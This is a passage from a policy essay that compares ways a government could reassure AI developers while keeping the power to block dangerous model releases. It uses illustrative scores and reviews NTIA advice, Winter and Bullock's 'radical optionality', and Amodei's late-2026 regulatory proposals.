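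Delaying an AI release by a few months would probably do little to protect people from an engineered virus, because vaccines and other defences can take years to develop. One country's restriction would help much more if other countries adopted it too.

Foreign developers could hold back a dangerous model, since they do not publish everything immediately. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to finish safety checks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The Chinese government has not settled how far it will support open weights. Barnett thinks an agreement between the United States and China is still possible, because the two countries lead in AI and could each bring their allies along. The pledge would make such an agreement harder, because the United States could ask China to hold back a dangerous model but could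 not offer to do the same.

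## What could a government promise instead?

A government can give developers some of the certainty they want and still keep the power to stop a dangerous release. It can promise not to restrict releases for a few years, or to restrict only the most capable models. It can also commit to acting only on published grounds, deciding quickly, or paying developers whose models it blocks.

These promises can be compared using the formula for the option's value. A promise's score is society's gain per class of models, relative to a government that never restricts anything and attracts no extra investment. With the base figures, full flexibility scores 5 − 2.85 = 2.15, and an absolute pledge that investors believe scores 2. A government that prevented all 5 units of harm, made no mistakes and attracted all the extra investment would score 7, so a better promise could score much higher than either.

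### A promise with an end date

A promise with a sunset clause suits developers who are training a model now. Models go out of date quickly, so a promise lasting two years would cover most of what a developer expects to earn from a model. It would do less for the owner of a data centre, who needs many years to recover the cost of building it.

The end date determines which classes of models the promise covers, and so which values of p matter. Suppose ten classes arrive one after another and the government promises not to restrict the first five. If the first five each have a 1 percent chance of being dangerous and the last five each have a 9 percent chance, the average is still 5 percent, and the promise scores about 4.1. If the riskier five come first, the score is close to zero, because the government can't restrict models while the risk is high, and by the time it can, almost any restriction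 would be a mistake.

Models are becoming more capable, which favours promising now and deciding later. But restrictions work best in the next few years, so e may fall as p rises. Nobody knows which change will matter more, which is a reason to keep the term short.

Legislators can also renew a temporary promise without thinking about it, as Congress did with its limit on spaceflight rules. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper on new technologies from climate to AI, recommends periodic review and updating as the default way to regulate them. A drafter could apply this by making the promise lapse unless an agency has published a new assessment of the models. Legislators could still ignore the assessment, but they would have to do so in public.

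### A promise for weaker models

A government could promise never to restrict models below a stated capability. This would protect most developers, who will never train a model that could help someone make a virus, along with the universities and start-ups that build on their work.

Such a promise divides the classes by p. Suppose nine classes in ten have a 1 percent chance of being dangerous and the tenth has a 41 percent chance, so the average is again 5 percent. If the government leaves the nine alone and keeps its power over the tenth, the score is about 5.7. The government avoids nearly all the mistakes it would have made and can still prevent nearly all the harm it could have prevented without the promise.

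It is hard to draw the line between covered and exempt models. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built one of the world's best reasoning models on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the comparison is rough, but the bill would probably have missed a model it was meant to cover.

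Size is no better as a measure. President Biden's 2023 order defined the models of concern partly as those with tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. NTIA pointed out that an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on several tests. Some tools for designing biological molecules have only hundreds of millions of parameters.

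Winter and Bullock would let an agency define the line and update it, since an agency can act faster than a legislature. This improves the rule but weakens the promise, because a developer two years into a project gains little from a line that officials can move next month. The government could reduce the problem by applying each new line only to models whose training starts after it takes effect, but the new line would then not cover a dangerous model already in training.

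It could also promise never to restrict a model that is no more dangerous than one anybody can already download. The government would then give up only the cases where e is close to zero, as long as officials compared models on each dangerous skill separately.

### Published grounds for restriction

An escape clause can serve the same purpose without separating weak models from strong ones. The government promises not to restrict any release unless the model meets a published condition, such as enabling novices to complete the main steps in making a listed virus. This if-then rule mainly changes m, the chance that officials wrongly restrict a harmless class.

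Suppose the clause lifts the pledge in 80 percent of the dangerous cases that officials notice and in no harmless ones, and that investors still trust the pledge. Compared with full flexibility, the government loses only a fifth of the harm it could have prevented, 0.2 × 5 = 1. In return it avoids all the mistaken restrictions, worth 2.85, and gains the 2 of investment. The value of keeping the option minus the value of this pledge is therefore:

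> 1 − 2.85 − 2 = −3.85

This pledge beats full flexibility comfortably. It also beats the absolute pledge, by the 4 units of harm it still prevents.

Now suppose the clause is so loose that it lifts the pledge in 80 percent of the harmless cases too. The pledge then holds only one time in five, and investors discount it to match:

> 0.2 × 5 − 0.2 × 2.85 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.03

The advantage is gone. Between these two cases, the pledge loses about 0.47 for every extra ten percentage points of false alarms, if investors judge the clause correctly.

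The wording of the exception therefore matters a great deal. Officials could apply "a serious threat to public safety" to any model that frightened them. A laboratory test with a stated pass mark is much narrower, and a company can run it before deciding how much to spend on a launch. But a narrow test can miss a danger that nobody thought of when they wrote it, and the government would then be as bound as if it had made the absolute pledge.

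*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes how published thresholds delay a response while people argue about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it, as has happened in climate negotiations. AI developers already publish thresholds, but these differ between companies, and outsiders have no reliable way to check them. The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 was partly of this kind, since Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the same jailbreak was. An independent tester whose findings bound both sides would help settle such disputes.

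Mengesha and colleagues also argue that a government needs to settle in advance who will act when a model crosses a threshold, and with what legal powers and staff. They rated what governments could do in various AI emergencies and found that, in the vast majority of cases, officials could not respond in time without preparing beforehand. They rated only 13 of 65 possible responses, at most twice each, so they treat the finding as an illustration.

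### A limit on delay

Developers fear an indefinite hold more than a short one. A government could promise not to hold any release for more than 90 days, which would rule out anything like the three-year pause on gain-of-function research.

A time limit on restrictions lowers L, the loss from a mistaken restriction, but it also lowers e, the share of harm a restriction prevents. In the earlier example of foreign competition, a year-long restriction prevented half the harm and a three-month one prevented an eighth. If a three-month mistake also causes a quarter of the loss of a year-long one, restrictions are worth 1.25 − 0.71 = 0.54. If the limit removes three quarters of what investors feared, and so brings in three quarters of the extra investment, it adds 1.5. The total is 2.04, slightly less than under full flexibility.

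A limit scores much higher if officials can extend it by persuading a judge that the danger is real. If judges grant a full year for 80 percent of the dangerous classes that officials notice, and for no harmless ones, the score rises to about 5.0.

The rule for a missed deadline also matters. Under the encryption rule of January 2000, a company could start selling 30 days after submitting a complete request unless officials objected. That default is sensible for a hosted model because the developer can withdraw the model later. If the same default applied to published weights, an overworked agency that missed its deadline would accidentally allow a release that can't be undone. Officials can also stretch a deadline by repeatedly declaring a request incomplete, so a drafter would need to specify exactly what a developer must submit.

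### Paying for blocked models

Compensation leaves the government free to act and protects the developer's money. In the formula, it mainly preserves G. Restrictions would still produce a gain of 2.15 even if officials were no better at judging models than in the base case. If investors also trusted the promise to pay, the full 2 from investment would bring the score to 4.15. The payments move money from taxpayers to developers without changing the total, apart from the cost of raising the taxes.

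A payment can be too large. In the earlier example of the developer deciding whether to build, the company earned 130 if it could publish its model and 40 if it could not. With a payment of 15, it still lost 75 if officials blocked the model, so it had good reason to make the model hard to misuse. With a payment of 90, it would lose nothing and might not bother. Large payments would also make officials afraid to block models. If they never blocked any, compensation would have the same effect as an absolute pledge and score 2.

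The government could combine payment with published grounds. It would list the conditions under which it might block a model, and repay the developer's training costs if it blocked a model that met none of them. Officials could then still respond to a danger that nobody had foreseen, though the government would have to pay, and developers would know in advance which kinds of model could be blocked without repayment.

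| Promise | Main term it changes | Score if it works | Score if it fails | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise (full flexibility) | None | 2.15 | | |
| Absolute pledge | All of them | 2.00 | | |
| End date after five of ten classes | p | 4.14 | 0.02 | The dangerous classes come first |
| Only models below a stated capability | p | 5.72 | 2.00 | The dangerous class falls below the line |
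| Escape clause with published grounds | m | 6.00 | 2.12 | It applies to harmless models just as often |
| 90-day limit that a judge can extend | L and e | 5.04 | 2.04 | Officials never win an extension in time |
| Compensation | G | 4.15 | 2.00 | Officials are too afraid of the bill to act |

The scores are based on invented figures, but the pattern is useful. Compensation is the only promise in the table that works without a better way of telling dangerous models from harmless ones. A government with poor testers should probably start with compensation, but one with good testers can do better by publishing its grounds for acting. The quality of a government's testing is therefore worth examining closely.

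### The capacity that the NTIA asked for

In 2024, under Biden, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered whether to restrict published model weights. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that "restrictions will never be appropriate in the future".

NTIA advised the government to keep the option of restricting open models and to watch for danger in three steps. First, officials would collect evidence, partly by testing the best closed models, because these show what open models will be able to do next. Second, they would keep a list of possible risks, including unlikely ones, with warning signs, thresholds and planned responses for each, and compare the evidence with the thresholds. Third, they would act where the extra risk from open weights clearly outweighed the benefit. NTIA also wanted officials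 to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model first showing an ability and an open model matching it.

NTIA admitted that the government could not yet do most of this, and the government never got much of the capacity NTIA asked for. The Commerce Department had proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and the steps they took to protect the models' weights. According to Winter and Bullock, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months, and none of them objected to the basic idea. Officials abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

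The testing centre survived, renamed CAISI, and tested several leading models in 2026, so the government knows more than it did. But no statute protects it, and Bullock (2026) notes that its British counterpart gets ten times as much money. Officials do not appear to have published a list of risks and thresholds like the one NTIA described, and they did not plan to publish the August 2026 testing framework either.

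The lead time has turned out to be short. For hacking, it was well under a year in mid-2026, while the White House took more than a year to write its latest policy on dangerous biology. A government that waits for a threshold before writing its rules will therefore almost certainly be late. NTIA mentioned export law as one possible basis for a restriction, and the Commerce Department used that law against Anthropic two years later, without the thresholds.

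### Building the power before using it

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend freely on being able to regulate well later. They call this "radical optionality". The argument rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that AI will transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
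- A technology that powerful, with military uses, will need some government oversight eventually.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

Supporters of the pledge are most likely to reject the third. Winter and Bullock defend it by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. They accept that governments overregulated nuclear power, at great cost, but point out that hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy warheads. They suspect that people who want no regulation at all quietly doubt that AI will become that powerful. Some surely do, but a person can expect very powerful AI and still fear a government that controls it more than a company that sells it.

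Winter and Bullock propose that developers publish their safety policies and give more sensitive details to the government in confidence. Auditors would later check both. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law. Governments would test models themselves, help companies guard their weights against theft, and pay enough to hire good engineers. Winter and Bullock also prefer rules that take effect only when something specific happens.

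They would spend almost without limit on this, reasoning that if the technology matters as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a measure with a 5 percent chance of helping is worth the money. The formula gives a more modest value for one class of models, where raising the chance of noticing a danger from 50 to 80 percent is worth 3. Their conclusion needs a much larger H, which depends on their assumption about how much the technology matters. A reader who doubts that assumption should want a limit on spending.

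Winter and Bullock also say the measures would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. That seems right for the paperwork, since a few reports a year cost a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars almost nothing, although they concede that audits are somewhat more burdensome. But investors worry more about what a well-informed and well-staffed government might do next, which is G in the formula. Winter and Bullock offer developers nothing to reduce G, since a government that avoids overregulation for now has not promised to keep doing so. However, better information lowers m, which should reassure an investor who mostly fears mistakes.

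They also criticise the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025. They argue that Congress, which enacted only 27 bills in 2023, would probably not have revisited the moratorium once it had passed. A pledge in a statute would be hard to reverse for the same reason.

### Objections from both sides

People who want no new powers say that regulators who have them will look for reasons to use them. Bullock accepts that he can't rule this out. In their essay, he and Winter reply that officials can't easily abuse reporting rules, testing and hiring, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They leave out broader emergency powers because of the risk of abuse. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government seemed to be using powers designed for wartime to punish a company over a contract.

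Supervision by politicians is a weak safeguard when the politicians are the problem. A reader who replied to Bullock's article pointed out that, a week earlier, the Supreme Court had ended the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now remove at will. It is also harder to build up expert staff in an agency that changes direction with each election. But refusing to build capacity would not have prevented the order against Fable 5, which relied on a law from 2018. Officials already had the power to act but lacked a good way to judge when to use it.

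Critics on the other side think the time for preparation has passed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic says that safety advocates, including his own company, spent years on measures that preserve options, such as transparency laws, because the risks were still too vague to regulate well. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws ended that period. He wants a system like the one for aircraft, in which qualified outsiders test the most capable models and the government can block or reverse a release that fails. This power would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

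Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. In September 2026 they introduced a "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act". Thierer and Nicholas Thielman say in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026) that it contains some of the most radical interventions ever proposed in an American bill.

Winter and Bullock thought in April that sweeping restrictions had no realistic chance of passing soon, so people who favor such restrictions should back optionality in the meantime. This is still good advice for anyone who wants results from the present Congress. It looks less safe for the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses, though the president could veto whatever they pass.

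### Amodei's outline of November 2026

By 30 November, Amodei wanted the law to cover more than releases. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a law on the most advanced models: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

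Parekh (2026) summarises the details in the newsletter *AI*. Developers would have to assess a model when they start training it or using it internally, because a model can be stolen or go wrong before release. The government could block training runs as well as releases, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. It would set capability thresholds and stop any model that crossed one without matching safeguards. States could pass stricter rules than the federal law in most areas, and companies that followed the rules could still be sued.

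The speed limit is a compulsory wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer can use a new model to help build its successors. Anthropic has imposed a wait of only 14 days on itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), which links the shorter period to investor pressure. Amodei says the company may lengthen its wait.

Amodei runs Anthropic, which these rules would cover and which had gone public that same month. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape for their own benefit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that testing and auditing are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but a business with many small custom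 models cannot. Karpf (2026) had raised a related point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* after Amodei's first essay in September, agreeing that the race between companies is dangerous but noting that Anthropic was winning it.

The charge has some merit, because rules that slow every company equally preserve the leader's position and audits cost a small firm proportionally more. But how much depends on where the law sets its thresholds. If the law applied only to the few most capable models, the small custom models that worry Sacks would be exempt, and the costs would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. If the thresholds became outdated, as the one in SB 1047 would have, ordinary businesses would eventually cross them, and Sacks would be right. Amodei is also asking for powers like the one the government had just used against his own company, which counts against the charge. Reason's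 *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026) makes the same observation more harshly.

Some critics think the plan does too little. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed the arrival of AI far beyond human ability by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, and the American lead is much shorter than that.

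The absolute pledge would rule out Amodei's proposed power to block releases, but a government could still adopt his waiting period and his controls on training. The pledge would therefore do very little for the largest developers, whose training runs officials would watch most closely. A small company publishing a modest model would get nearly the full protection of the pledge, but a promise limited to weaker models would protect it just as well.
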